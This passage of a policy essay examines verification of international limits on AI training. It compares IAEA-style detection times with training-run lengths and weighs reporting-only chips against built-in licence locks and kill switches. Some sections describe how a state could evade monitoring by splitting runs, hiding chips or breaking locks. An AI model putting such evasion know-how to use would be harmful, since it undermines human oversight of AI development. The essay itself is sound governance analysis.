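| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

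These conversion times assume that the state has already built the facilities, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. The same assumption makes sense for AI, because a state could test its code and prepare its data in small, legal training runs before starting the forbidden one.

In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. The IAEA could therefore meet its goal and still discover the diversion after the bomb parts were finished. Cochran found this puzzling. He accepted the estimated conversion time of 7–10 days for metal, partly because he calculated that American scientists had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he argued that even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and that 7–10 days was not enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the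 board to report to the Security Council. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

For the most dangerous materials, IAEA inspections work mainly by deterrence. Governments have more time to respond if a state never holds those materials. This is one reason the 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium to 3.67% enrichment, which falls in the slowest row of the table.

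### How long a forbidden training run takes

For AI, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the length of a training run:

time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

The earlier figure for Nvidia's H100 was 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips carry out 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

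| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The slow response of 258 days would interrupt a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips just before it finished, but would come far too late for the same run on 100,000 chips. The fast response of five days would be in time to interrupt the run on 100,000 chips, but not on a million.

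OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic had about 818,000. The largest site in September 2024 had about 100,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days, down from about a month just over two years earlier.

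The limits on response time differ between countries. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, enough to complete the run in 22 days. If a treaty gave governments ten days to respond, they could interrupt the run at Zhangbei but not at Abilene.

Three days is close to the minimum for a site of a million chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that companies do not necessarily devote a whole site to one training run. Chips also tend to spend more time waiting for one another when more of them share a run. A government in a hurry could clear a site of other work, but it would probably still need more than three days.

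Runs could also become faster as developers use more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. At the same speed per chip, they would complete 10^26 operations in 28 hours. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run could be split among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and they expect a state that wanted to hide a run to do this.

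### Why nobody knows how large a dangerous run is

The IAEA can base its deadlines on physics, which determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. There is no such figure for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and they set their limits low because they think setting them too high would be much worse than setting them too low. Two open models released in 2025 were already above the 10^24 operations at which their ban starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. At the speeds in the table, a million chips could repeat either run in under four hours.

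The size of a dangerous run is also likely to fall as algorithms and data improve. If a run that needs 10^26 operations today needed only 10^25 in a few years, the time on 100,000 chips would drop from 29 days to about three. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research partly for this reason. If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, the time governments had to respond would shrink each year, even if no state added chips.

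A state could also start with a legal model and train it further in a forbidden way, which might need only a small part of the computing used to train the original. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first and usually largest stage of training, but note that future agreements may have to cover later stages and the everyday use of finished models.

Declared chips send prompt reports, but there are so many of them that a training run could finish in days. A state with 10,000 undeclared H100s would need 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, which would give governments plenty of time to respond. But undeclared chips send no reports, so governments might never learn that the run had begun.

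### The compute overhang

Under a reporting-only agreement, a state keeps all its chips, and they can still do forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie call this unrestricted capacity a "compute overhang". A state that decides to break the agreement can stop its permitted work and start a forbidden run the same day, because it does not have to build or unlock anything.

The overhang grows as states install more chips for permitted uses such as answering users' questions. It is already large, since the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A single developer can control a sizable part of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* put Google DeepMind's share at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of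 2025.

The violator's rival has an overhang too, so it can respond to a forbidden run by starting its own. If both states have a million chips and equally good methods, the violator's lead is the time its rival takes to start, for example five days. Both states would then be racing with all their chips, although Aarne and Petrie add that fear of such a race might discourage cheating.

Governments could reduce the overhang without putting an off switch in the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger amounts of data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. A state could install faster cables, but this would take time and inspectors could see the work. The method would require physical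 access to the data centre, but not access to the owner's code.

### Which measures work in time

Once governments have decided to act, measures can take anywhere from hours to months. The times for power, cloud access, deliveries and sanctions are rough estimates, while the others come from IAEA rules and treaties.

| Measure | Time to take effect once ordered | Effect on chips already in hand |
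|---|---|---|
| Host state cuts power to the data centre | Hours | Stops them, unless the site has its own generators |
| Cloud provider cuts off a customer | Minutes to hours | Stops that customer from using them |
| Short-notice inspection | From under 2 hours to a week | None, but inspectors can find out what the chips are doing |
| Supplier stops deliveries | Days | None; limits future supply |
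| Sanctions | Weeks to months | None; limit future supply or raise other costs |
| Suspension of the treaty | At once to 3 months or more | None; frees the injured state to use its own chips |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Usually 3 to 6 months | None; frees the state that leaves |

Only the first two stop chips that the violator already uses, and both need the cooperation of whoever controls the building or the account. They work well when a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it. Malaysia could disconnect a data centre on its territory within a day, and an American cloud company could lock out a foreign customer even faster. But a host state that is breaking the rules won't cut the power to its own data centres.

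Even a successful shutdown may only interrupt a training run. If a data center loses power on day 20 of a 29-day run, the state still has checkpoints of a model that is about two-thirds trained. It can finish the run elsewhere unless inspectors secure those checkpoints.

Inspections are the quickest measure that a treaty organisation could carry out itself. For routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though it can make some visits unannounced. States that have accepted the agency's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, must admit them to other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the inspectors are already visiting the site. In exceptional cases the notice can be even shorter. If an AI agreement had the same rules, inspectors could be in a suspicious data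 centre on the second day. They could not stop the run, but if a state refused to admit them, other governments would have a good reason to take stronger measures.

Halting chip deliveries won't stop a training run that will finish in a month. It matters more if the violator plans several years of forbidden work. Sanctions also can't stop a short run, even when they raise the violator's costs.

If a state refuses to stop, other governments may have only sabotage or military force left. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose provides for disrupting superintelligence development if necessary. An attack could stop chips within hours, but the decision to launch one would be the hardest to make quickly, and a mistake could start a war.

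### Suspending or leaving a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for suspending a treaty. If one of two parties commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

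That last option helps little with a limit on training, because a state cannot train a powerful model against only one country. A further rule in the convention fits better, as it allows any member except the violator to suspend its own obligations if a breach radically changes the position of every member. Arms-control treaties are the usual example, and a secret training run large enough to change the balance of power would probably qualify.

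The procedure is slow, however. A state has to tell the other members what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months for objections, "except in cases of special urgency". If another member objects, as the violator presumably would, the states involved have to seek a peaceful settlement. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

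Arms control treaties usually require three to six months' notice before a state can withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that led to the decision. The INF Treaty required six months, so although the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, it could not leave until August. States sometimes dispute even these rules. In 1993, North Korea halted its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the notice period ended. In 2003 it argued that it needed to wait only one more day to leave.

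These periods are far longer than a run of 29 days, let alone one of three days. If an injured state has to obey the limit throughout a six-month notice period, the violator gets a six-month lead. But a long notice period is useful when a state wants to leave openly, because it gives the others time to prepare. An AI agreement could therefore require long notice for withdrawal but allow immediate suspension once reports or inspectors had revealed a serious breach. It would have to define a serious breach narrowly, so that a state could not use a minor fault as an excuse to escape the limit.

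### Could a state win in a single dash?

In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could briefly break the rules and gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react. They argued that, with reports arriving almost in real time, the state would have to finish "perhaps in a matter of hours", which they did not find particularly plausible. But they accepted that reporting-only agreements would become unstable and dangerous if important states came to believe that a state could gain such an advantage in time.

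This claim is harder to rely on now because training has become much faster. When they wrote, the largest site on Epoch AI's list had about 200,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed about two weeks for a run of 10^26 operations, compared with three days at Abilene. AI research may be speeding up too. In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised part of an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially. METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

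Doubling the pace of research would not shorten a project of many months to a few hours. Scher and colleagues, who worry about rapid progress more than most, write that AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". A state would also need time to test a new model and use it, for example to break into its rivals' military networks or design new weapons. Aarne and Petrie still seem to be right on the narrow point about hours.

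But the dash only has to be shorter than the whole response time, and reporting is usually the shortest part of that. If governments took the 258 days of the slow case, a violator would have more than eight months. If AI research had doubled in pace, the violator could make as much progress in that time as once took about 17 months. A state that expects its rivals to hesitate might reasonably think that is enough. Aarne and Petrie's argument holds only when the injured state is ready to start its own run within days of a warning. The faster AI progresses, the further ahead the violator can get with each day of hesitation.

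### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments can shorten the slowest steps by deciding before any violation what they will do about one. An agreement might set a timetable such as this:

- Within 24 hours of a serious anomaly, the operator has to explain it and admit inspectors.
- If inspectors have not got in after 48 hours, the host state has to cut power to the building.
- If the power is still on after 72 hours, the other members may suspend their own obligations.

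Attribution would no longer delay the response, because the host state would have to act regardless of who was responsible. The process would start automatically and continue unless governments agreed to call it off. The anomaly itself would have to start the timetable, because the Iran snapback showed that governments can wait a long time before starting an automatic procedure. A three-day response would be fast enough for a 29-day run, but not for the quickest possible run on a million chips.

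Shorter deadlines also leave less time to recognise a false alarm. When the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing, it usually accepts about a 1% chance of a false alarm to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. That is tolerable for an annual test. With the same false-alarm rate, testing 500 data centres every day under an AI agreement would produce about five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year.

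The agreement could wait for a site to fail the test several days in a row:

| Failures in a row needed to start the timetable | False alarms a year at 500 sites | Share of a 29-day run already over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,800 | Up to 3% |
| 2 | About 18 | Up to 7% |
| 3 | About one every five years | Up to 10% |

Waiting for three failures seems worthwhile when the run takes 29 days, but it would use up all the time available if the run took three days. The table's figures also rest on the assumption that false alarms on different days are independent. In practice a broken network switch can stay broken for a week, so the true number of false alarms would be higher. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce that number, but the monitors would then miss more real violations.

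Governments can limit the damage from false alarms by using the least disruptive measures when the evidence is weakest. An unnecessary inspection inconveniences an honest operator for a day. Cutting the power unnecessarily would set a training run back a few days, since it can restart from its last checkpoint, but could be much more serious for a data centre that serves hospitals or banks. If a false alarm led to suspension of the agreement, both sides might start forbidden runs before anyone found the fault, and persuading them to stop would be difficult.

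Hostile states could also exploit a fixed timetable. An attacker who cut a data centre's network cables and blocked the road to it could make an honest rival miss the first two deadlines. A violator could set off harmless alarms for months until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. Some official therefore needs the power to pause the timetable, and the agreement would have to limit each pause to a day or two so that the political decision did not become the slowest step again.

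## When is reporting enough, and when would chips need built-in enforcement?

A chip that blocked forbidden training runs would make most of that timetable unnecessary, because nobody would have to cut the power. But whoever wrote the chip's rules, or held the keys to change them, would gain some control over every data centre that used it.

### An agreement that the chips apply

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on reporting with ruleset-based agreements, in which most or all of the chips block forbidden work, such as training a very large model that has not passed a safety test.

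Someone has to be able to update the chips' rules as AI develops. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of powerful states, called approvers, hold signing keys, and the chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each set of rules expires, after which the chip locks down, so owners cannot keep using an older, looser version. If the approvers can't agree on new rules in time, a majority of them can extend the current ones.

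No state can leave an agreement enforced by locks built into chips overnight, because it can't unlock its own chips and would have to make or buy unrestricted ones. At the rate Huawei shipped AI chips in the first half of 2026, shipping a million would take more than ten months, which would give other governments time to react. With chips that only report, a state could begin forbidden work the same day. However, the world's 20 million or so existing AI chips have no such lock, so a state that wanted to leave could use those until their owners retire or surrender them.

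Chip-applied rules are most dangerous when only one side defeats them. Suppose a state finds a flaw that unlocks a million of its own chips, and its rival discovers the cheating after five days. If the chips were reporting-only, the rival could start its own run at once and would be five days behind. With chip-applied rules, the limit would still bind the rival's chips, and the cheating state would not sign new rules to free them. If the rival needed another 90 days to unlock its own chips, the cheating state would have time for about 30 runs of 10^26 operations at three days each.

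An agreement between only the United States and China would be especially vulnerable, because a majority of two approvers means both. A country that cheated could refuse to sign an extension of the current rules and wait for its rival's chips to lock down. If there were three or more approvers, the honest ones could at least extend the rules and keep their chips running.

An escape clause for two states is hard to write. If either could free its chips by declaring that the other had cheated, a state planning to cheat could make the same declaration. The chips could instead unlock 30 days after a state publicly requested it, which would prevent a sudden exit. An honest state would then lose 30 days instead of 90.

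Despite this risk, built-in enforcement has one advantage. If chips reliably refuse forbidden work, it matters much less who owns them or what else they are doing. Inspectors would still have to look for tampering, but governments might leave most AI chips untracked. An owner who cares more about privacy than about freedom to run any program might find built-in enforcement less intrusive.

### Why buyers and rivals might refuse an off switch

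On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors, or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, and Washington had let it resume sales to China about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

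Nvidia gave a longer answer in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. It compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car you bought. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it wanted to sell chips in China, but foreign buyers also have good reasons to dislike such a switch.

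The security argument is strongest against a secret command that could disable every chip, and weaker against an expiring licence, which buyers would know about and which doesn't need a stop command. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the chip's second processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. The licensing authority could still stop the chips by not renewing their licences, and an attacker could do the same by keeping the authority's servers offline until the licences expired.

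A state that runs banks, hospitals or armed forces on chips with built-in enforcement would worry that a rival might use the enforcement against it in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory. A foreign supplier of reporting-only chips has no such power. Aarne and Petrie add that verification gives governments no new way to restrict anyone directly, because users know what they are proving and can refuse.

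Mistakes are also easier to correct when the chip only reports. Suppose a faulty landmark server produces wrong location readings for 100,000 chips on a Friday evening, and nobody repairs it for 60 hours. Officials return on Monday to false alerts, but the chips have kept working. If the chips had locked themselves instead, their owners would have lost 6 million chip-hours, worth $12 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A one-week grace period before locking would avoid this loss, but it would also let a real violator use the chips for another week.

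### What reporting leaves buyers worried about

The Chinese regulator treated location reporting itself as a security risk, so removing the off switch would not have answered its complaint. It named "tracking and location" as well as "remote shutdown", according to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

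Nvidia's post explicitly opposes remote disabling and supports diagnostic and monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* interpreted it as opposing tracking too, but the post does not quite say that.

Fleet Intelligence fitted that description while it was optional. Now that Nvidia is making it compulsory, foreign operators will know about the software but can hardly refuse it if they want more chips. Dille (2026) noted in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia's announcement came the week Jensen Huang was due to testify before Congress. A foreign buyer might reasonably wonder what Nvidia would accept under stronger political pressure.

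It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's objection is about security, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Chow reported that Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other measures in July 2026, but that does not resolve the uncertainty, because the package also restricted sales.

Some of the worries are reasonable whatever Beijing's motives are. A rival could steal location records. A firmware update could also add an off switch later, and the Chip Security Act does not rule this out.

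Designers can reduce both risks. A chip could prove that it was in the permitted country while revealing its position only to the landmark operator. Owners could inspect outgoing messages, and the chip could accept updates only with their approval. But nobody could then force an owner to install a security patch, so a known flaw in the reporting system might go unfixed for years.

### When penalties come too late or not at all

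Petrie and colleagues think built-in enforcement would be most useful where ordinary deterrence fails, either because a terrorist group doesn't care about punishment or because a powerful state can resist it. A group that has smuggled chips into a hidden building can ignore a request for reports. If the chips need licences to run, they will stop when their current licences expire, even if nobody can find the building.

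Licences also avoid the long delays that followed most treaty violations. Officials would still have to decide to withhold a licence, but they would not then need to assemble a coalition or persuade a court.

Some harms can't be undone, however quickly governments respond. Training produces a large file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If somebody copies a dangerous model's weights to a secret site, governments could not retrieve them even if they received a perfect report an hour later. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could guard against this by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could use them.

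They also accept that enforcement in a few data centres would do little to stop a state willing to break the rules openly, because the state could move the work to unrestricted chips. The lock can prevent forbidden training only once most of the powerful chips have it. Reporting is useful sooner, because reports from a few sites can at least show what those sites have been doing.

### A draft treaty with both kinds of enforcement

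The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and it combines reporting with several kinds of enforcement. The treaty's technical body would choose from a list of monitoring methods that includes "remote deactivation capabilities", which would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The draft therefore permits remote deactivation but does not require it.

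A stricter provision needs no special chips. If the technical body decides it cannot be sure what some hardware is doing, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors or other monitors check that it stays off.

The United States and China, the two most powerful members, could probably protect themselves from both measures. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would act only by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. As written, the draft therefore seems to let each country block the deactivation of its own chips. The provisions would work much better against other countries.

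The draft sets short deadlines for disputes. An accused state has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council then agrees on an inspection, the state has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A government that waited for the explanation would see inspectors enter after about six days at the earliest. Declared sites would already be under continuous monitoring, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need only three days to finish a run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit.

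If these procedures fail, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft treats them as a last resort and normally expects sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. But a member could act without the Council's permission, and the Council would review the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think this improves deterrence and lets the treaty limit the use of force.

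The draft therefore requires the two powers to agree before the Council switches off a chip, but lets either of them bomb a data centre alone. That weakens the argument that leaving out an off switch is always the gentler choice. If the realistic alternative is an air strike, a state might prefer its rival to be able to stop the chips without killing anyone.

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a state that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. The draft omits stronger safeguards that they mention, such as letting the United States and China each install kill switches in the other's clusters, or requiring several states to approve every chip's licence. They describe their approach as minimal deterrence.

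The technology may not be ready soon in any case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal chip mechanisms, able to withstand a state secretly trying to defeat them, would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to make new chips or modify old ones. Until then, the draft relies mainly on people and equipment inside data centres.

### Designs in between

**Licences withheld only from missing chips.** A licensing server could automatically renew the licence of every chip that reports, and refuse only chips that their owners had declared lost or that had not reported for a long time. This would deal with much of the missing-chips problem. A state that falsely reported losing 4,500 working chips a year would have 9,000 hidden chips after two years, but with three-month licences only about 560 would be working at any time.

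It is difficult to decide who should sign the licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. That protects owners well, but a state that was hiding its own chips would sign for them. Another party therefore has to hold a key, and it could in principle refuse to renew every licence. The owner has to trust that party, or software that both sides can inspect, to refuse licences only for missing chips. Longer licences would give the owner more time to respond if the party abused this power, but with a one-year licence about 2,250 hidden chips would be working at any time.

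For exports, chips could lock themselves when they were too far from an approved landmark. Aarne and Petrie note that the landmark's owner could control where chips worked but could not single out individual devices. If Malaysia ran the landmark for chips sold there, the United States could not shut them down without Malaysia's help, but a chip smuggled into China would still lock. The United States would have to trust Malaysia to protect the landmark's secret key, and Malaysia would have to trust that the chips contained no other way to shut them down.

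If members combine reporting with penalties agreed in advance, they can shorten the political decision without giving anyone a key to another state's chips. But they have to trust one another to impose the penalties, even when doing so is expensive or inconvenient. Scher and colleagues mention that members could strengthen this commitment by putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a member left the agreement. The host would then have much the same power as the holder of an off switch, and might use it for its own purposes.

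Governments could start with chips that only report, and add enforcement later by consent. This would let them begin before anyone had built a reliable lock, and learn how often the reports were wrong before letting chips act on them. Scher and colleagues describe a similar path in a hypothetical scenario. In it, the United States and China begin with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and later test ways to check how chips are used before accepting binding limits.

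Adding the lock would be risky. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could delay installing the new rules until its rivals had done so, and would then be the only one able to break them. States could reduce this risk by converting a tenth of their chips at a time and proving that each batch was converted before starting the next, but chips that a state claimed to have lost would remain a problem.

Buyers might ask for a guarantee that enforcement won't be added later. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which a chip's rules can only become more permissive. Buyers would not have to fear a future off switch, but governments could never add one, even if a disaster convinced everyone that it was needed. Buyers should know before they pay whether a chip allows enforcement to be added later.

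### Which conditions favour which design

A rough comparison can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that somebody attempts a violation with probability *v* in a given year, and that a successful one causes harm *H*. With reporting alone, governments fail to stop the violation in time with probability *f*. With built-in enforcement, the violator defeats the lock with probability *b*, and mistaken or abusive shutdowns cost *F* a year. Built-in enforcement is better when:

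*v* × (*f* − *b*) × *H* > *F*

In an invented example, *v* is 5% and *H* is 100. If governments fail 70% of the time and the lock fails 20% of the time, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so the lock is worth having if the harm from wrongful shutdowns is below 2.5. If governments fail only 10% of the time, the left side is negative, and reporting is better even if the lock never stops an honest user.

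The comparison assumes that a violator who breaks the lock can also falsify the reports, which is likely if both depend on the same key. It also assumes that attempts are equally common under both designs and that every successful violation does the same harm. A good lock might discourage attempts. But if a violator broke the lock on its own chips while an honest rival's chips stayed locked, the violation would do more harm than one under a reporting-only agreement.

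Faster harm raises *f* because governments have less time to respond. If the violator depends on a supplier or host state, that party can respond effectively, which lowers *f*. This dependence may also make an attempt less likely. Greater confidence that governments will act likewise lowers *f* and may discourage attempts.

Unreliable reports are a less clear argument for enforcement. They make governments slower to respond, but a chip that locks itself based on bad readings will also stop a larger number of honest users. If an attacker can extract the key that signs the reports, the lock may be vulnerable too. Built-in enforcement helps most when the main problem is that chips stop reporting, because a chip that doesn't receive a new licence stops working even if nobody knows where it is.

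| Situation | Most important condition | Design that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| An established cloud company that wants more American chips | It depends on its supplier and has a business to lose | Reporting only |
| A shell company that sells chips and disappears | Officials may never find anyone to punish | Licences withheld from missing chips, or a location lock |
| Two rivals with their own chips, when a violation takes many months | Each can respond before the other gains much | Reporting with penalties agreed in advance |
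| The same rivals, when a violation takes days and cannot be undone | Governments cannot decide quickly enough | Rules applied by the chips, if neither side can secretly defeat them |

The condition in the last row may be impossible to meet. If a violation takes days and a state can break the lock, neither design is safe, and governments would have to limit the number of chips instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this in their draft because it would also end the safe uses of AI that they want to keep.
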